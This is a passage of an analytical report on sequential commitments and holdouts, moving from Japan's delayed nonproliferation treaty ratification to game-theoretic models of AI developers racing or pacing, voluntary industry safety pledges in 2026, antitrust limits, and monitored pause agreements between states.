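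Japan obtained something close to parity by delaying a commitment that it was apparently willing to make on the right terms. The European states had used the same tactic. The five non-nuclear-weapon members that had signed the treaty waited for a satisfactory inspection agreement before ratifying together in May 1975.

Inspection terms cannot explain the whole delay, because Japan took more than a year to ratify after the provisional agreement. Some members of the governing Liberal Democratic Party did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons while China had them. Others objected to a treaty that let five states keep their weapons and prohibited everyone else from acquiring any. The government also wanted reassurance that the United States would continue to protect Japan. The treaty failed to pass the Diet, Japan's parliament, in 1975 and passed only the following year.

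These motives are hard to separate. A government facing opposition at home had good reason to emphasize inspection terms abroad, since the IAEA could improve those terms but could do nothing about China's weapons. Parity may have been a condition for ratification, or it may mainly have given the treaty's supporters an answer to their critics.

Japan also lost fairly little by waiting. It continued to import nuclear fuel and technology under bilateral agreements that already provided for IAEA inspections. If suppliers had refused to trade with countries outside the treaty, Japan would have lost much more by delaying for six years.

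### Who judges, who pays and what restrains the hub

The three cases differ most in what a partner can do if it thinks it has received worse terms.

| | South Korea | United Arab Emirates | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it sought equality | A promise about future chip tariffs | A promise about future nuclear agreements in the region | Delay until it had comparable inspection terms |
| Who judges equivalence | The United States | Neither side alone; they consult | Japan, before ratifying |
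| Must it match the other party's price? | Unclear, but Washington appears to want more investment | Unspecified; a matter for talks | Yes, through an adequate national inspection system |
| What it can do if dissatisfied | Protest or withhold cooperation elsewhere | Request details and talks | Refuse to ratify |
| Effect on the hub | Did not prevent a separate deal with Taiwan | Did not prevent a path to enrichment for Saudi Arabia | The IAEA agreed to comparable treatment |

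Japan had the strongest position because it could judge the terms before it committed. Korea and the Emirates signed first and then depended on the hub to keep its promise to compare terms later. These cases favor holding out if the partner can wait. Japan could wait, but Korea faced an immediate tariff and the Emirates wanted reactors.

Unlike the clauses in the tobacco settlements, neither American clause places an automatic burden on the hub when it gives another partner better terms. Washington can give Taiwan or Saudi Arabia a better agreement and then decide how to respond to Korea or the Emirates. A partner that expects this will be less reassured by the clause, and a later partner has less reason to believe that the hub can't improve its offer.

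The clauses may still have some diplomatic value. Korean ministers can point to a written promise in each round of talks, and the Emirates has a right to ask for information that it might not otherwise receive. But the clauses are most useful to partners that have other leverage. In early 2026, Korea's SK hynix held more than 56% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and Quinn argues that Korea should use this position to get specific commitments before Washington finalizes its tariffs. If he is right, Korea should use its leverage to replace the comparison with a stated quota and a stated investment requirement.

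## What do the models predict for AI developers?

The three-developer example treated restraint as a single decision, but a real developer can slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

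### Racing and pacing

Three numbers describe the state of the competition at any moment: the capability of each firm and a safety threshold.

- Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time.
- The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot influence.
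- If the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the yearly rate at which it happens. It may rise with the distance above the threshold.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability and falls, but more slowly, as its rival's capability grows. Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. Pacing means the firms develop at full speed up to the threshold and then at speed *g*, which creates no risk.

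Suppose, with invented numbers, that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%. The firms discount future profits at 30% a year, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. The outcome depends on the hazard:

- Below 10% a year, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so pacing cannot last.
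- Between 10% and 25%, either outcome can be an equilibrium. At 15%, pacing together is worth five times a firm's current yearly profit and racing together four times. But a leader that slows down while its rival races gives up 25 percentage points of growth to avoid a 15% hazard, so it keeps racing.
- Above 25%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races on. Pacing is still an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

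In the middle range, each firm will pace only if it expects the other to, like Tabarrok's residents with their dike.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier, whereas Barrett found that countries cooperate least when they have the most to gain. The results differ because a disaster in this model destroys the firms' own profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it affects firms in no other way, and they note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to society. More worryingly, a disaster that hurt the public but left the developer in business would give it much less reason to slow down.

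### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress reduces what a firm gains by racing, because pacing firms can then develop almost as quickly. Whether this ends the race depends on how the hazard behaves near the threshold. The table varies the speed of safety progress and leaves the other numbers unchanged. One unit of distance is a year of development at full speed.

| Speed of safety progress | Hazard is 15% anywhere above the threshold | Hazard starts at zero and rises by 4 points per unit of distance |
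|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Racing or pacing | Racing only |
| 0.8 | Pacing only | Racing or pacing |
| Close to 1 | Pacing only | Racing or pacing |

In the middle column, crossing the threshold even slightly brings the full hazard. Faster safety progress reduces the reward for racing but not the danger, so racing eventually stops being an equilibrium. In the last column, faster safety progress also means that racing firms move past the threshold more slowly, so the danger shrinks along with the reward. Racing then remains an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed.

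Spending more on safety research can therefore make pacing possible, but each firm will pace only if it believes the other will too.

A higher hazard also favors pacing. A lower discount rate does too if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst risks of a race come late and patient firms give them more weight. With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect which outcomes are equilibria.

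### How a lead changes the choice

If one firm is ahead, it alone determines the risk, so a follower doesn't improve safety by slowing down. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down and let it catch up. If safety is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever. In some cases, the leader races a little further before pausing.

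Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects to happen after the follower catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if both firms race once they are level, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down. If both pace instead, slowing down is worthwhile. The follower behaves the same way in both cases until it catches up, so a rival that keeps racing after the leader slows down has not necessarily refused to cooperate.

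*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise by developers to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. Firms have less reason to cut safety to win if the winner must give away much of the profit. The promise has an activation threshold, since it takes effect only if every competitor joins.

These models build on one by Armstrong and others, in which safety work slows a firm down, so a leader does only as much safety work as its lead allows. Suppose a firm values a rival's safe victory at half as much as its own, and values each donated dollar at 60 cents. If nothing is donated, the leader's payoff from a safe victory is 1.

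| Leader's advantage | Chance of avoiding disaster without the clause | Share of profits the clause must claim for full safety | Leader's payoff without the clause | Leader's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 87% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 53% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | None | 1 | Below 1 |

A leader that is only just ahead gains the most from the clause, even though it must promise the most. One with a comfortable lead gains nothing by joining because it can already be fully safe. The clause takes effect only if everyone joins, so this leader's refusal would block it, but in this model that does no harm because the leader is safe anyway.

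Firms often find it easier to agree to a clause donating a share of their profits after they learn each other's capabilities than before. They can then pick the smallest share that brings full safety, while an early clause can guarantee full safety only if it requires them to donate all their profits. In Bova and colleagues' main example, with two firms, this early clause is acceptable only if the firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. For a late clause, 50 cents is always enough. In some very dangerous competitions, however, firms find the early clause easier to accept.

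Bova and colleagues still advise against waiting, because a clause takes time to negotiate and safety research should start early. They argue that early signers would rarely want to leave. The exception is a firm that discovers it has a comfortable lead. That firm may also be the one best able to ignore its promise. The clause's original proponents worried that a company with a huge windfall could disrupt legal proceedings against it.

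### Progress that rivals cannot see

The version of Fudenberg and Koh's model discussed so far assumes that each firm can see its rival's capability immediately. In another version, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new system, after a fixed delay. A firm can use the delay to race in secret and build a lead that its rival will never close.

With the numbers above, pacing fails at a hazard below 10%, however short the delay. It can survive a delay of up to about four months at a hazard of 11%, up to about 1.8 years at 15%, and of any length at 25% or more. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research shorten the delay, so firms can rely on each other in more cases. Evaluators don't guarantee pacing, because racing is an equilibrium at every delay.

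This version makes the doubtful assumption that an AI system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a report in May 2026 on the risks from agents that companies use internally. If undeployed systems are dangerous too, the case for giving evaluators early access is stronger than the model implies.

### Commitments that leave refusers free

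Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, had earlier asked whether a pact between two developers needs to punish those who refuse to join. Developers in their model either take safety precautions, which are slow and costly, or skip them and risk losing everything in a disaster. Before choosing, they can commit to each other to take the precautions. The commitment holds only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down as a sanction. A developer that never commits can take risks without being sanctioned.

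If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and leads to disaster 60% of the time, the approximate payoffs per round are as follows.

| First developer | Second developer | First developer gets | Second developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 51 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 61 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 31 | 31 |

If a developer promises safety unconditionally, its rival gets a payoff of 61 for staying out and 51 for matching the promise. If the developer promises to be safe only with a partner that has also committed, a rival that refuses gets 31, which is 20 less than it would get by matching, even without a sanction. The threat to take risks is credible because a developer whose partner refuses gets 31 by taking them and 1 by staying safe. In the three-developer example, by contrast, two developers preferred to go ahead after the third refused.

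Sanctions are needed against a rival that signs and then cheats, because without them it could get 61. Han and colleagues find that cheaters persist if punishing them slows the punisher down too much. Results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

They also argue that leaving developers who refuse an agreement free from sanctions avoids over-regulation. With these numbers, developers are collectively better off taking risks if the chance of disaster is below 33%, and a sanction on everyone would stop them from doing so. But this comparison counts only the developers' own payoffs. Benefits to two companies would hardly justify a 30% chance of a disaster that harms other people. The model also assumes that many developers gradually copy whatever works for others, which only loosely fits an industry with a handful of leading firms.

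### What should follow a first commitment?

Together, the models predict that rivals will match a first commitment if the danger to their profits is high, they can check compliance quickly, and the first developer would resume racing if they didn't match it. An unconditional promise encourages rivals to free-ride. Rivals have little reason to respond to a promise from a developer that is well behind, because that promise does not affect the frontier.

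In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing and releasing more dangerous AI systems, to make pausing depend on its lead over competitors. This fits both models of a leader. A developer without a lead reduces no risk by stopping if its rival keeps racing, while one with a large lead can wait without falling behind. The policy therefore limits free-riding. It also contains an indirect offer to rivals, because a rival that slows down increases Anthropic's lead and brings Anthropic closer to the point where it would pause too.

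But if two closely matched developers both adopted this rule, neither would pause. Bova and colleagues' table suggests that the danger is greatest when competition is close. In that case, a promise to pause if named rivals also pause would work better, provided the companies could verify it and the law allowed it.

In September 2026 Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This is the clearest example of one company's commitment prompting another's. It fits the models, since evaluators make later restraint easier to trust and each company benefits more from having them if the other does too. But it is weak evidence about pausing, because a company can admit evaluators and continue at full speed. Breaking the pledge would mainly damage a company's reputation.

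Both companies have since asked for rules that would bind others. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November their leaders separately called for tighter controls and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models. As in the three-developer example, restraint benefits a developer only if others share it, so it makes sense that both companies want a general rule. Stricter rules might also burden smaller competitors more.

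### The joint pledges of 2026

Companies made most of their other promises in groups. In a joint pledge, unlike a sequence of bilateral agreements, everyone accepts the same text and nobody receives chips or other concessions in exchange. The agreements between the US testing body CAISI and individual developers are closer to the bilateral case.

The table compares three joint pledges from the autumn of 2026.

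| Pledge | Companies that took part | Notable absences | Condition that others join | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | None announced | None in law |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and six others | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | None announced | None announced |
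| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Meta, xAI | None announced | None announced |

The six companies signed the Accord at the same meeting, so none of them took the risk of going first. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the Accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

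The Paris Call is more demanding. Its signers accept some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies and the leaders of six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French president's office announced no timetable or sanctions.

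Several governments took part in the Paris talks but are not on that list. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* names the British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury secretary among the participants. The text remains open to new signers, who would join on the same terms and so neither gain a concession nor lose anything by waiting.

The Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September, are even less like a contract. Executives from the six companies attended the launch, and the principles state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Attending a launch commits a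 company to less than signing would, so the names in the table's last row are weaker evidence of support than those above.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a stronger, global agreement at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. A company that expects binding rules within a year might sign a voluntary text to influence them, or it might drag its feet and save its concessions for the negotiation over those rules.

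Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all three pledges. Meta and xAI joined only the one at the White House, while Microsoft joined only the two in Europe. The host and the politics of the occasion probably influenced who signed more than the amount of restraint required did, since Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord, which appears to require less. None of these pledges shows that a company stayed out to benefit from others' restraint, because they require so little of it.

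A breach could still harm a company indirectly. Han and colleagues note that insurers, grant agencies and government action against deceptive business practices can support voluntary standards. For now, the larger risk for a company that ignores the Accord may be that governments turn its measures into law, a possibility mentioned in the Accord.

### Earlier and later signers

The 2023 pledges to the White House are a better example of companies signing in sequence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The second group's commitments mirrored those of the first, so the later companies won no better terms by waiting, and an MFN clause would have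 had no difference in terms to equalize.

All seven early signers made further commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, but only two of the eight later signers, Cohere and IBM, did so. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists 16 companies that made commitments there, including xAI and China's Zhipu. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was far more demanding than the testing and information-sharing promised in 2023, though the companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others.

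The first group to sign contained most of the leading American model developers of the time, while several companies in the second sold chips, data services or business software and had less reason to attend a summit on frontier models. Signing early therefore does not show that a company is more committed, and any comparison of how well the two groups kept their promises has to separate the effect of signing early from these differences.

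The government can also make it harder for later companies to decide whether to sign by keeping an agreement's terms private. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A small developer that can't see what the large ones accepted doesn't know whether signing would put it at a disadvantage, so it has good reason to wait.

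### How antitrust law affects the order

American antitrust law discourages developers from solving the problem by signing a pact together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agreed to delay new products, a court could treat the delay as a limit on output, which is among the most serious violations. A safety motive may not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

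Section 1 applies only to agreements, so developers that each decide independently to pause do not violate it. Separate announcements are therefore legally safer than a joint one, although a court can infer a secret agreement from parallel conduct and other evidence.

This pushes developers toward making promises one after another, and the first developer to promise has no assurance that anyone will follow. A conditional commitment would protect that developer, but "we will pause if you do" looks like an offer, and a public acceptance would make the exchange look like an agreement. The law therefore creates the most difficulty for the type of promise that works best in Han and colleagues' model. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on evaluators carries less legal risk because it does not limit what either company sells.

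There are several replies to this concern:

- Pacing does not require an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm simply responds to what it observes. But in the middle range of hazards each must also expect the other to pace, and the more explicitly they discuss it, the greater the legal risk.
- Courts often weigh the benefits of joint safety standards against their effect on competition. Shared testing methods and incident reports are much easier to defend than a joint pause.
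- Competitors may jointly ask the government to impose a pause, since American law generally protects joint lobbying even for rules that would reduce competition. A pause that the law requires of everyone also removes the need for a private agreement.
- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement, and Congress can pass an exemption. The department's assurance does not stop private lawsuits, and an exemption could take a long time.

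Critics of government intervention warn that it could protect the profits of established companies. Fudenberg and Koh's results give some reason for caution about private agreements too. With the numbers used above and a hazard of 15%, two firms could both earn more by taking long turns at developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. This cooperation would keep exposing everyone else to the risk of a disaster. An antitrust exemption should therefore specify the safety measures it covers and require outside verification, so that companies cannot use it for whatever arrangement suits them.

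## What do the models predict for states that share compute?

Antitrust law does not stop two governments from agreeing to pause AI development, but neither can be sure the other will keep its word. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how closely two states would have to monitor each other for a pause to hold, and whether they would still want a pause after paying for the monitoring.

In the model, one state leads and the other is six months behind. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to stop making its AI systems more capable or to continue in secret. A state that learns of cheating in time restarts its own program, and both race.

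### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan gives each state four invented payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

- *C* is the payoff if both pause: 2.5.
- *T* is the payoff from advancing in secret without a timely response: 3.2.
- *R* is the payoff if both race: 1.0.
- *S* is the payoff from waiting while the other advances: 0.6.

These numbers are based on a 10% risk of catastrophe if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race.

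Monitoring adds three quantities. The intensity *m* is the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret program. The response window *w* is the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough to matter. The cost *η* is what each state pays per unit of *m*, here 27. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The chance of exposing a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*).
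2. A cheater gets 1.0 if exposed in time and 3.2 otherwise. Pausing honestly is at least as good if e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) is no more than 2.5 − 1.0.
3. This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. This number, *ξ*, measures the temptation to cheat. Monitoring deters cheating if *m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*.
4. A joint pause is worth *C* − *R* = 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. This requires *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η* = 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.
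5. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so 0.032 findings a month are enough to make cheating worse on average than complying. That rate would expose only 32% of cheaters in time, and the rest would succeed. A government that would accept at most a 10% chance that cheating succeeds would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either state would pay for.

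### Why the window shrinks

The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This is because 81% of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and it has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer.

A pause keeps the gap in capability constant, but both states continue to build data centers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts to cheat a year into the pause has four times the compute it had at the start, so it catches up faster.

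| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Each state's gain over racing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

After 18.9 months, the window falls below 6.89 months. From then on, the states could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the pause is worth.

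The date of month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs, so it is not a forecast. It falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months, and to month 14.8 if a state needs one month to restart its program after a discovery. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date back to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start. The states can also move the date back to month 25.5 by committing to equal safety research, which makes the pause more valuable. The window still shrinks in every version that has one.

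Gan does not model states that sign late. Judging by the table, though, if two states stopped first and negotiated inspections afterwards, a year of negotiation would cut each state's gain from 0.64 to 0.30, and 19 months would eliminate it. If they race while they negotiate, the gap between them also changes, and the table no longer applies.

The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final capability level first after it restarts. If only the final level mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

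### How danger affects the threat to restart

Deterrence works only if the state that discovers cheating would restart in response. With the payoffs above it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. In the more dangerous scenario that Gan simulates, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so at the start of the pause the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race. At that point, no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research lowers the risk over time, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive, so an agreement could hold for only a little over four months.

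Fudenberg and Koh found that greater danger makes restraint easier for companies. For states, greater danger makes a pause more attractive, but it can also weaken the threat that sustains the pause.

### What the follower gets without signing

The simulations also show that the follower has a strong incentive to free-ride. If both states race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A one-year pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%, and a one-year pause by both reduces it to 27%. The follower's signature therefore reduces the risk by only 2 more percentage points, and the follower would catch up with the leader by refusing to sign.

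The other state's signature matters more for a longer pause. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a joint two-year pause reduces the risk to 7%. These figures assume that all danger ends once one state reaches the final level. If the other state's program remains dangerous after that, the risk is 94% with a one-year pause by the leader alone and 79% with a joint two-year pause.

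### Paying with compute

If the leader gave the follower chips in exchange for signing, the response window would shrink. Gan compares followers that are all six months behind but rely on their own research to different degrees. The first column below measures that research by the share of the leader's compute needed to produce it.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Response window at the start, in months | Last month in which the pause holds |
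|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

In this comparison, followers that do more of their own research also absorb less from the leader. A gift of chips would not reduce what the follower absorbs, so it would shorten the window by more than the table suggests.

The danger comes from chips that the follower could use in secret. Access to a jointly supervised data center, or to chips that block forbidden work, would be safer to offer, but it would be worth less to a state that wants chips for its own military or frontier models.

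### When would a leader join?

In Gan's example the two states have equal stakes, but a leader that expects to win the race might be harder to persuade. Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simpler model for this case in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An agreement that preserves the current balance of power is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth more, 1.5 in their example, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state joins if the value of winning, multiplied by its chance of winning and the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is less than 1.

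If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state joins as long as its chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie write that even a state with an 80% chance may want to join under plausible values. With the values in their example it would not, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and joining is worth 1. The risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 17% for that state to join.

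Alternatively, the laggard could offer concessions. The table uses the same values and a 10% risk of catastrophe.

| Leader's chance of winning | Racing is worth to the leader | Racing is worth to the laggard | Concession the leader needs | Most the laggard would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | None | 0.46 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.87 |

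At 80%, the leader would accept as little as 0.08, but it can see that the laggard would give up to 0.73, so it has a reason to hold out for more. It also gains by waiting if it expects its lead to grow, since the minimum it would accept rises from 0.08 to 0.22 between the last two rows. A laggard should therefore make its offer early, while the leader is still unsure of winning.

Compute is a poor concession here because the leader already has more of it. A laggard would have to offer something else, such as market access, raw materials, stricter inspections of its own data centers or a larger share of permitted training for the leader.

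The model probably makes joining look too easy because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, an acknowledged simplification. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of nothing, racing is worth 1.17 to a leader with an 80% chance of winning, and the laggard would give at most 0.37. That leaves much less room for a deal, though one is still possible. The result also depends on the value of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a state with an 80% chance of winning joins without a concession only if the risk of catastrophe is above 37%.

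### Commitments built into chips

Both models depend on quick detection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes to achieve this by sealing a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. This processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. It could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or any other detail. If somebody opens the case, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer certify anything.

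The same device could also enforce rules. In one version, it would block a very large training run until several states had approved it. In another, all major states would have to sign any change to the rules, and a chip that did not receive a signed update every few months would stop working. No member could leave overnight, because it could not rewrite the rules on its own chips. In principle, a state could also make a conditional commitment without either side having to trust the other, by letting its chips enforce a limit only while another state's chips certified the same limit.

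However, states can hold out again each time the rules need renewal. If every major state must sign the next update, any of them can threaten to shut down everybody's chips unless it gets concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of signatures extend the existing rules. But if one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If two of three are needed, two states can act together against the third.

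The models predict that an agreement that only verifies compliance will be more stable than one that enforces it. Under verification alone, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once. Under enforcement, a state that has secretly learned to disable the controls can gain a lead while its rival's chips are still restricted. The weakness of verification alone is that every member keeps chips it could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapses.

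All this assumes hardware that can resist a determined government. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of it is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would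 have to be in a monitored facility.

Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. MIRI describes the rewards for joining and the penalties for staying out in a separate post. Members would get access to the coalition's supervised data centers for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and have part of their costs paid. Outsiders would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and could sabotage forbidden projects.

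The prospect of losing the chips would strongly deter smaller states from free-riding. As with the divide-and-conquer offers described earlier, each supplier that signs makes exclusion worse for the states that haven't. It also matters less here that stable coalitions tend to be small, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. MIRI considers it virtually impossible for an outsider to make the most advanced AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all join.

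The design does less to discourage holding out. The founders would do much of the monitoring when it is most expensive. MIRI presents this as a way to make joining easier for smaller countries later, but it also gives them a reason to wait. The coalition could correct this by reserving more compute for early members or by reducing its financial help a little each year. A member that wants to leave would have 12 months to help disable its large clusters and other dangerous assets, so a state could not easily join for the chips and then leave.

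None of these incentives works on the two founders. Neither can threaten to exclude the other from a coalition that does not yet exist, and the United States already has the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. In Gan's model, the follower takes a year to catch up, but the United States would still give up its lead for nothing if China never paused. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt, and propose a staged approach that begins with transparency. Small steps limit the risk of going first, though they also give each side a chance to stall.

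### A treaty that pauses only when inspectors find danger

The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would require less at the start. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to admit auditors, and governments would have to pause a model's development if their AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The treaty's listed provisions don't make a pause conditional on other states signing.

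A leader may find this easier to sign than a halt because the leader would pay for audits now and give up its lead only if a model proves dangerous. A state that expects to win might accept a pause when winning would probably be fatal, by the same reasoning as in Aarne and Petrie's model.

States could then free-ride while belonging to the treaty. Safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so each government would largely judge its own companies' models. A government that passes a doubtful model keeps the commercial benefit but shares the danger with everyone. Another state's institute would need enough access to check the result.

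The treaty also offers outsiders less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes shared benefits and trade as the most promising incentives, but the treaty provides for neither. A state therefore has little to gain by holding out and little to lose by free-riding. The paper also reviews a proposal by Robert Trager and others that would add a trade incentive by requiring certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That would work only if the largest markets took part, and the treaty itself needs both the United States and China to be effective. A leader that refuses to sign first would therefore block this design as well, although it would have less reason to refuse.

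### Pax Silica

Neither treaty exists. The closest example of states joining a compute arrangement one after another is Pax Silica, a partnership on the chip and AI supply chain centered on the United States. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among those that signed its declaration in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates attended the first summit without signing, then joined in January 2026. Qatar joined the same month and India in February. The partnership expanded again in June, and the San Francisco Declaration followed in November.

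The countries that joined in January and February signed the same declaration as the first group, so waiting did not get them better terms in the text. Any special terms would be in their separate deals with Washington, which is where South Korea's clause on chip tariffs appears.

The founding declaration is a nonbinding statement about secure supply chains. It does not require members to test models, limit training or admit inspectors. It has no MFN clause and does not promise any member a specific number of chips. Like the developers' voluntary pledges, it involves so little commitment that the partnership's quick growth is weak evidence that states would accept real sacrifices. Testing that would require a later declaration that makes chip access depend on a safety commitment.

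The United States has not made membership a condition for buying chips either. In November 2025 it authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Emirates had not yet signed the declaration, and Saudi Arabia was not among the December signers. The United States required security measures and reporting to prevent diversion of the chips, and the Emirates had also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those they build at home. Neither country had to slow AI development or test its models in return.

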